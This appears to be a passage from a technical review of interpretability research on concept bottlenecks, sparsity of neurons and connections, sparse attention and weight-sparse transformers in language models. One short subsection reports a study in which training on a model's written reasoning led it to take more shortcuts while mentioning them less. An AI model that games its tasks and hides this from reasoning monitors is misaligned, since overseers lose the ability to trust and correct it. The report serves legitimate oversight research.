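One of his tests used the CUB bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The leaky model had a bypass, a set of 500 extra units that f could read alongside the concepts and that had no assigned meaning. He compared it with an independently trained model that had no bypass:

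| | Leaky model with the extra training term | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (%) | 73.3 | 47.6 |
| Concept score (area under the ROC curve, %) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

Interventions also helped the leaky model more overall. For each species, he then listed the five units with the largest weights in the prediction. The two models' lists shared 4.3 units on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two models trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

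This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make interventions fail, and Kalampalikis and colleagues similarly use a restricted bypass to keep models accurate when concepts are missing. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally easy to explain, because the five largest weights can match while 500 smaller ones jointly decide many of the answers. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units often matter. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. But that model's predictions follow entirely from its concept scores, although the scores can't explain the correct label, which the model gets wrong more often.

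The better choice therefore depends on the purpose. A radiologist who wants to give a model hints may prefer the leaky one, but 47.6 percent is the relevant figure for judging whether a task can be done through named concepts.

### Language models with concept layers

The list of concepts is even less complete for a language model, because no short list of topics or tones determines the next word. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues build text classifiers that predict from concept scores alone, but their text-generating model adds a parallel set of units with no assigned meaning. An adversarial training objective discourages these units from carrying the named concepts. This makes it easier to steer the text by changing a concept score, as with benign leakage, but all other information about the next word can still pass through the unnamed units.

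Steerling, a language model from Guide Labs, also lets information bypass its named concepts. Its internal signal is divided among concepts that people have named, further concepts discovered during training, and a residual for the rest. Good performance from the complete model therefore doesn't show how well it would perform with the named concepts alone. Finding out would require measuring the loss with the residual removed, and again with the discovered concepts removed as well.

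### A leak in written reasoning

Something similar can happen when people read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that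 training on the reasoning had taught the model to leave them out.

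## Is computation sparse in networks trained without a constraint?

Leakage and retraining both make it hard to draw conclusions about the original model from a constrained one. Researchers can avoid these problems by studying an ordinary trained network and counting how many of its parts matter. The count depends heavily on what they treat as a part. In recent studies, it has ranged from about 200 neurons for one grammatical choice to tens of millions of connections in a tiny model.

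### Four things to count

A network can be sparse in at least four senses:

| What is counted | The network is sparse if |
|---|---|
| Active neurons | few neurons matter on any one token |
| Active features | a few directions from a long list describe the activations on any one token |
| Connections | few of the weights between parts matter on any input at all |
| Parameter components | the weights can be split into pieces, few of which matter on any one token |

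The earlier matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6) shows that the same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. The matrix has no zeros, so the input (1, 1) uses all four weights. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one points along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 2). The same input then activates one coordinate and uses one weight.

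The freedom to choose a basis makes "sparse in some basis" too easy a standard. If we can choose separate bases for a matrix's inputs and outputs, the singular value decomposition makes any matrix diagonal, even one filled with random numbers. A claim of sparsity means more if one fixed basis works for many inputs and for every part of the network that reads the same activations.

Inside an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the directions of individual neurons matter to the computation. Researchers call these directions a privileged basis. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we applied it along axes turned 45 degrees clockwise, (1, −1) would come out unchanged. No activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so we have less reason to expect any one of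 them to be meaningful.

### How many neurons are active?

Interest in this question grew after *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li et al., 2022) reported that only a small percentage of MLP neurons were nonzero on a typical input to ReLU transformers trained without a sparsity constraint.

Counting zeros no longer works for most language models. As *Prox* (2026) explains, models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the layer's input x:

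activation = (w_up · x) × SiLU(w_gate · x), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

With SiLU, a negative gate usually makes the activation small but almost never zero. For example, SiLU(4) is 3.93 and SiLU(−4) is −0.07. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 94.8 percent of values were exactly zero after ReLU, compared with 0.0002 percent after SiLU. Yet in another comparison at the same size, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that ReLU and SiLU gave about the same final loss.

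Exact zeros therefore depend mostly on which activation function the designers chose. Even in ReLU networks, zeros may not mean that the task needs few neurons. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that the weights of these networks drift during training in a way that produces sparsity, so some of the sparsity may be a by-product of optimization.

For gated models, researchers instead set the weakest activations to zero and measure how many they can remove before performance drops. They do this separately for each token, without retraining the model. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of activations that can be removed tends to rise with model size, and that pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerate some sparsity.

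The 23-model test by inneratom-ai adds the actual numbers. It allowed each model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had measured, then found how many neurons the model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the other families of dense models (those without experts):

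| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The choice of budget probably makes the large models look sparser. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, 2.9 percent is about 0.06 nats. By the earlier scaling law, that is like shrinking a 270-million-parameter model by about a quarter, but a 27-billion-parameter model by about 70 percent. A budget that allowed every model the same proportional cut in size would require the large models to keep more neurons.

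A fair test should also compare the results with how concentrated the activations of a dense computation would be. If activations followed a normal distribution, the strongest 7.8 percent would hold about 38 percent of their total squared size. If each activation were the product of two independent, normally distributed numbers, a crude model of gating, that share would be about 60 percent. A gated network with random weights would therefore look somewhat sparse too. This doesn't explain away the results, because squared size is not the same as effect on the loss.

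The 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept also covers only neurons in the experts that the router chose to run in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They left one expert that always runs untouched. Including that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together.

Mixture-of-experts models aren't really unconstrained either. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that they can use as little as 2 to 15 percent of their parameters on each input. Their designers impose this constraint from the start of training, so the dense model families are better evidence about what ordinary training produces.

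### Two hundred neurons for one choice

Predicting any word in any text takes tens of thousands of neurons per token, but a narrower prediction may need far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject.

They compared pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two phrases by the slope of the model's preference for the right verb with respect to that activation. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set the rest to their average activations. The best results came from a method called RelP, which computes the slopes on a copy of the model with its nonlinear operations replaced by linear approximations.

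Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues report two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to these scores on sentences not used to choose them. Faithfulness here compares only outputs, so it is a narrower notion than this topic usually requires.

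The completeness score makes this better evidence than most pruning results. In the earlier example of 100 noisy copies, the deleted half would have worked as well as the half that was kept. Here the MLP neurons outside the circuit could barely do the task, so they did not contain a ready substitute for it.

However, the 200 neurons account for only one distinction, between singular and plural. The attention layers kept running, and the other neurons kept their average activations, which preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

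Arora and colleagues also show how much the choice of basis matters. Earlier work looked for circuits in the outputs of MLP layers, which required about 100 times as many units as using the neurons' activations. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the output, so one active neuron can change every coordinate of the output. Much of the evidence that neurons were a poor basis for circuits came from measuring these outputs instead of the activations. With activations and RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs.

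The connections between neurons looked less sparse. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness.

They then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

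These interventions show that the chosen neurons matter, but the selection was partly manual. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand before tracing. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Clean is not the same as sparse

A network could use few neurons on each token and still be hard to interpret if every neuron had many unrelated functions. Recent arguments about "clean" neurons are mostly about whether neurons have unrelated functions.

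Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He contrasts this with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

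He calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy" and later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as one concept branching out, but a stricter judge might count two. The figure also depends on how many weak activations are included, and much of the extra information in SoLU models seemed to be hidden in those activations.

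Tigges and colleagues partly address the concern about weak activations by showing that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron.

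Some of the selectivity may come from the router rather than the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose routing depends less on the token's identity.

A model can run only a few experts at a time without each expert specializing in one subject. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when it would run and grouped them by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment and 1 for an expert with a single coherent domain. One possible reason is that subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.

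Another way to judge a neuron is by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a Llama neuron that responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test would not detect a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts on different tokens.

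They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore interpretable but not very concentrated. The single neuron that could switch an answer from a capital to a state seems to be a convenient place to control the answer, not where the model stores its knowledge of geography.

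*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This supports treating neurons as meaningful units, but it doesn't show how many of them a typical computation needs.

### A hundred million connections

The connections between units could be dense even if each unit has a clear meaning. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out the effect of each interpretable unit on every other.

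The units are the vocabulary's 4,096 tokens (as both inputs and outputs), 1,024 positions and 4,096 features. The features come from a transcoder, a separate network that predicts the MLP layer's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. There are about 21 million virtual weights directly from tokens and positions to output tokens, and 331 million in total, counting those that pass through attention or the features. The model stays the same except that the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in separately.

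With only 2.9 million parameters, the model can't set 331 million virtual weights independently. Suppose five tokens must each predict their own partner through a residual stream with two dimensions. One solution spreads five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and gives each partner the same direction as its token. Each token then has these virtual weights:

| Output | Virtual weight | Effect of deleting it |
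|---|---|---|
| Correct partner | 1 | loss rises |
| Two nearest wrong partners | 0.31 each | loss falls |
| Two farthest wrong partners | −0.81 each | loss rises |

The weights of 0.31 make wrong answers more likely and exist only because the directions have to share two dimensions. Turner and colleagues call such connections "interference weights", which they define as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

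They measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they delete it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source unit and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. If w is 2 and the source is active at strength 1 on 1 percent of tokens, the effectiveness is 0.0042 nats when p is 0.3 but only 0.00002 when p is 0.001. A large weight can be ineffective because other paths have already ruled out its target.

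The largest weights in a model are not necessarily its main rules. In the real model, for example, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token.

Deleting the least effective weights first had these effects on the loss:

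| Virtual weights kept (%) | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15 | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 70 percent of the virtual weights thus barely reduces performance, but it leaves 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the model. When the researchers kept only 1 percent, about as many as the original parameters, performance was much worse.

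Choosing the weights in a better way might not help much. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights, and 47.6 percent had a positive average effect. Some of those averages may be noise, because about two fifths of the sample had negative averages, and an average based on noise would be positive half the time. But tens of percent of the weights still had a statistically clear benefit. In the five-token example, 15 of the 25 virtual weights are helpful, although the task has only five pairings, because suppressing a wrong answer also counts as helping.

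Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43 percent of the virtual weights (about 8 million) provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6 percent (about 45 million) provide 99 percent. The 2.43 percent figure is based on only about 190 weights in the sample, and neither estimate accounts for what happens when many weights are deleted together. If 90 percent is enough, the model looks fairly sparse relative to its 331 million virtual weights, but it still has more connections to explain than it has parameters.

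Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is dense in this basis. They suspect that the choice of basis is the reason, and suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech. For example, if 1,000 French words each make the same 1,000 French words more likely, there are a million virtual weights between them. A single "French" unit could replace these with 1,000 connections in and 1,000 out, so changing the basis would reduce the number of connections, as with the rotated matrix but on a larger scale.

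Like the pruning results, this result concerns the parts of the model used across all inputs, not those used on any one input. At any position, the model reads one token and one position, so at most 8,192 of the 21 million direct virtual weights to output tokens (0.04 percent) can be active. The result may also not hold for larger models, since this model was trained on only 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

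### Splitting up the weights

If neither neurons nor features give a sparse set of connections, perhaps researchers should look for components in the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition aims to split a trained network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. In the earlier two-by-two matrix, for instance, the input (1, 1) needed only the first rank-1 piece.

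An early version of the method required researchers to specify roughly how many components should be active on each input, which is the number we want to find. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that this number is usually unknown outside toy models, and that setting it too high or too low made the right components hard to find. Its method instead learns how important each rank-1 component is on a given input by ablating components at random.

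The latest version, called VPD, also tests the components under adversarial ablations. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* reports that only a small fraction of the components is needed to account for the model's behaviour on any given input. The model has only 67 million parameters, according to *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*. Linsefors points out that VPD found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. She takes this as evidence against superposition in those layers, since superposition would require more components than neurons.

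VPD is a promising test of intrinsic sparsity because the original weights stay fixed and the components have to account for them. But the method searches for a decomposition with few active components, so finding one is less surprising. As with learned pruning masks, a useful check would be to decompose an untrained network of the same size and count the components needed.

VPD may also struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token uses all of them, according to a comment on the announcement post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Another reader objected that transformers don't seem very sparse, but thought that small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they model probably does.

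### How far is intrinsic sparsity supported?

The best-supported claim of sparsity is that a minority of a language model's neurons account for most of its computation on any one token. The evidence comes from networks with frozen weights, so adaptation can't explain it, and the pattern appears in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The evidence is stronger for some narrow choices, where a few hundred neurons are enough to make the choice and the rest can't replace them.

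The claim that a model uses only a few parts is much weaker for ordinary text. A large Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons, more than a fifth of its total, to keep its loss within a fairly generous limit. The number of neurons needed per token also rises with model size, which limits how much of a large model we can call spare capacity. If the extra neurons were mostly idle, that number should have stayed about the same.

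Little evidence so far suggests that a short list of connections can describe the whole of a network trained without a constraint. A better basis might make such a description possible, and parameter decomposition is a serious attempt to find one. Until someone finds such a basis, we can't assume that a small circuit found in a constrained model was already present in the original.

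## Does retraining for sparsity expose the old computation or build a new one?

When researchers can't find a sparse description of an ordinary network, they can train the network until it has one. Even if performance stays about the same, the training may have replaced the original mechanism rather than exposed it. Researchers have tried this with attention and with weights. Both kinds of sparse model are much easier to follow than ordinary ones, but the evidence that they work the same way is weaker.

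### A gate on every edge

For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones. Each pair of tokens is an edge along which information can move, and ordinary attention gives every edge a weight above zero. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models to give nearly all edges a weight of zero.

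Attention weights depend on the dot product of one token's query vector, qᵢ, with another token's key vector, kⱼ. The method uses the same dot product to set the probability that the edge is open:

P(open) = 1/(1 + e^(−qᵢ·kⱼ))

The computer draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability and multiplies the edge's attention weight by it. Suppose that a token can attend to three others, and that each head has 64 dimensions, so the softmax uses the dot products divided by 8:

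| Dot product | Attention weight | Probability that the edge is open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.993 |
| −5 | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| −6 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The probabilities add up to the expected number of open edges, which is 1.00 here. Training can reduce this sum because it changes smoothly with the weights, unlike a count of zeros and ones. In this example, the head would almost always pass on 0.65 times the first token's vector and nothing from the other two.

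The closed tokens still leak a little information because they contribute to the softmax denominator, so changing the third token could change the 0.65. Each open edge also carries a full vector, and the MLP layers are unconstrained.

To protect performance, Draye and colleagues minimize the expected number of open edges on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target τ. Training looks for the weights that minimize

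expected open edges + λ(loss − τ)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and training returns to closing edges. The method therefore uses up whatever rise in loss the researchers allow. The final loss is their choice, and the result of the experiment is the number of edges left.

### How much attention was left

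| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Sequence length (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open edges per token in each head | about 0.07 | about 1.1 |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. The last row assumes the percentages are of the token pairs that the model allows. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so it used about ten edges per token across all of them.

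Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss. By the earlier scaling law, GPT-2's extra 0.02 nats is like shrinking the model by 8 percent, but OLMo's extra 0.04 nats is like shrinking a 7-billion-parameter model by about 44 percent. These figures are rough because the law comes from a different family of models. OLMo still kept most of its performance on several benchmarks.

The sequences were short, but a preliminary test suggests that the method also works on longer ones. The researchers trained a dense and a sparse version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 5 billion tokens, with a context of 8,192 tokens. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, the dense version scored 91.8 percent and the sparse one, with about 0.4 percent of its edges open, scored 91.9 percent. At that length, 0.4 percent is still about 16 edges per head for an average token.

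The sparse models were easier to analyze because their circuits were smaller. To find a circuit, the researchers ranked the heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer, then kept the fewest that preserved 90 percent of that preference. For copying a letter from a repeated string, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is more interesting because the training objective counted edges but not heads.

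### Redundant or reorganized?

Draye and colleagues take these results to suggest that much of a transformer's attention is redundant, but their own toy example suggests that the sparse model may instead compute differently. They trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on open edges, and both learned to add correctly. In the sparse network, the first layer attended to the digits being added, and the second attended to the carry only when there was one. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread across all the positions.

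Spread-out information isn't necessarily redundant, since the ordinary network may have needed all the pieces to recover a digit. The example shows that addition has both a diffuse and a sparse solution, and that the penalty influences which one training finds. But neither network started from the other, so the example doesn't show what happens when a network with a diffuse solution is pushed towards a sparse one.

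Comparing GPT-2 before and after the sparse training gives more direct evidence. On two tasks, 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions. Individual edges overlapped with the strongest edges of the corresponding original head by only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads matched at random. The researchers conclude that sparse training reorganizes the computation instead of just removing unimportant edges, and they say preserving the original circuit was never their goal. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with calling the original attention redundant, unless "redundant" means only that some network can do the task with less attention.

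The head overlap is hard to judge without knowing the number of heads compared. For example, two random sets of 60 heads from 144 would share 42 percent on average. A dense copy trained for as long would also drift somewhat from the original, and that drift would be the right baseline for both measures.

Even so, this is the closest match so far to the three signs of rerouting. Draye and colleagues report that imposing a hard limit on the number of edges after training breaks a model's performance if the weights stay frozen. With retraining, the model loses little performance and mostly uses different edges afterwards. However, the frozen test used a different rule for closing edges, and they don't report how much performance fell.

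Some of the closed edges probably did nothing useful in the original model. Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to collect often puts its weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. A gated head can collect nothing instead. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stayed high through the later layers, while in the sparse version it fell to about zero from the sixth layer on. Sparse training therefore seems to have removed some useless edges and moved the computation done by others elsewhere.

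### Training makes attention more concentrated

If sparse fine-tuning only exposed an existing pattern, it should barely change the attention weights. In *SpargeAttention2*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked this in a video diffusion model. When they dropped each token's smallest attention weights while keeping 60 percent of their total, they could drop 51.3 percent of the weights before sparse fine-tuning and 56.9 percent after. When they instead dropped 40 percent of the weights, the error in the layer's output was 0.490 before fine-tuning and 0.412 after.

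Training can reduce how much a bottleneck discards by concentrating attention on fewer tokens. If a token's attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, keeping only the largest discards 40 percent of the total. If training changes them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same rule discards 20 percent. The model adapted to the bottleneck in this way, but the shift was modest, and attention in language models may respond differently.

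Some methods encourage this adaptation deliberately. *SSA* (2025) describes training that alternates between full and sparse attention and adds a loss that pulls the full-attention outputs towards the sparse ones. This encourages full attention to concentrate on the tokens that sparse attention would select.

Other models use sparse attention almost from the start. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, trained a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. A small scoring network rates the earlier tokens, and each group of heads can then attend to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens. The loss was nearly indistinguishable from that of a model with full attention throughout training. The researchers also converted a full-attention model after 2.6 trillion tokens and trained it for the remaining 0.4 trillion:

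| Test (%) | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model trained with sparse attention from the start beat the converted one on all four of these tests, though not on every test in the study. Lai and colleagues suggest that early sparse training lets a model's representations adapt to the sparse pattern, but this is still a guess because the study included only one training run of each kind.

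This bottleneck is also far wider than the one in GPT-2. Each head can attend to up to 2,048 tokens, so the bottleneck excludes nothing in texts of that length or shorter. At 128,000 tokens, however, the converted model could attend to only 1.6 percent of the text at a time. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 percent on RULER at that length, and the full-attention model scored 72.0 percent.

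*Why Attend to Everything?* (2026) reports a similar match for a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with a perplexity of 13.82 for sparse attention and 13.89 for full attention. That model was trained on only 2 billion tokens, less than one for every three parameters, which may be too few for a difference to appear. As with other from-scratch constraints, neither result shows that full-attention models already attended selectively.

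### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues limited the connections between a model's parts instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough.

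With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections needed elsewhere, so training should favor keeping each concept in very few channels.

To see whether this made the models simpler, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with every other part held at its average activation. They measured the 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier by counting the connections in these circuits. The search can produce misleading circuits, but the researchers also found that removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model made the model much worse at the task.

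The clearest example decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, or points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and 9 connections. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
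2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
3. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them for this task. A person might therefore be able to find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are less isolated. For example, one that counts brackets uses 6 channels that have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

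This simplicity requires 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train the sparse models and to run them. Much of the problem is hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units better suited to scattered weights. Training is also inefficient, because many neurons stop responding to anything and the computer must still calculate updates for weights that are currently zero.

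Researchers can choose a sparse and a dense model with the same loss, but the sparse model needs much more compute to reach it. Training on more data improved the sparse models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so the circuits may be simple partly because the models haven't learned very much.

### Do dense models contain the same circuits?

If dense models used the same circuits as sparse models in a more tangled form, the sparse models would be worth their loss in performance as a guide to the dense ones. Gao and colleagues offer some early evidence that dense models do use the same circuits in this way.

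The most direct test uses bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. At each layer, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes any difference from the dense model's predictions when the translated output of one model's first layers is run through the other model's remaining layers.

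The researchers then used the bridges to steer the dense model. In a sparse model, they picked the channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and calculated how its activation would change if a double mark became a single one. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, produced a weaker effect in the expected direction.

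These results are good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along a direction that the bridge can find and that the model's later layers use. They are weaker evidence of a shared circuit, since the dense model could compute the same property by different steps. The sparse model was also trained to match the dense one, so the two should agree to some extent. A sparse model trained without bridges might not translate as well.

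The other test came from understanding the circuit for nested lists, where the sparse model must output either one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both, but the same two among 20 tokens give 0.1, and the model wrongly closes only one.

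Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the sparse model would fail on long lists, and confirmed it in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is more convincing than a matching loss, but different mechanisms could share this weakness. Any model that averages over the text would have it, and long lists might be harder for other reasons. A stronger test would be to find the corresponding signal in the dense model, check that it shrinks as the list grows, and see whether restoring it corrects the answer.

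The sparse and dense models also tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This could be because some tokens are hard to predict whatever mechanism a model uses.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Below the level of circuits, sparse and dense models look very different. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a rule for those places, such as "the current token is a digit". The rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only where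 the rule didn't apply had to undo at most 25 percent.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule (%) | Passed reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and training text. The drop between the columns also shows how easily a rule that only fits the sample can seem to explain a weight in a dense model.

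One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers in general, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Part of the gap may also arise because few individual weights in a dense model have a large effect, which leaves little for a rule to explain. A dense model could still perform the same steps using groups of weights.

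Korznikov and colleagues found a similar contrast between the neurons of their sparse model and those of a dense model with the same loss. Working only from a neuron's description, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would respond to a passage 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for the dense one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

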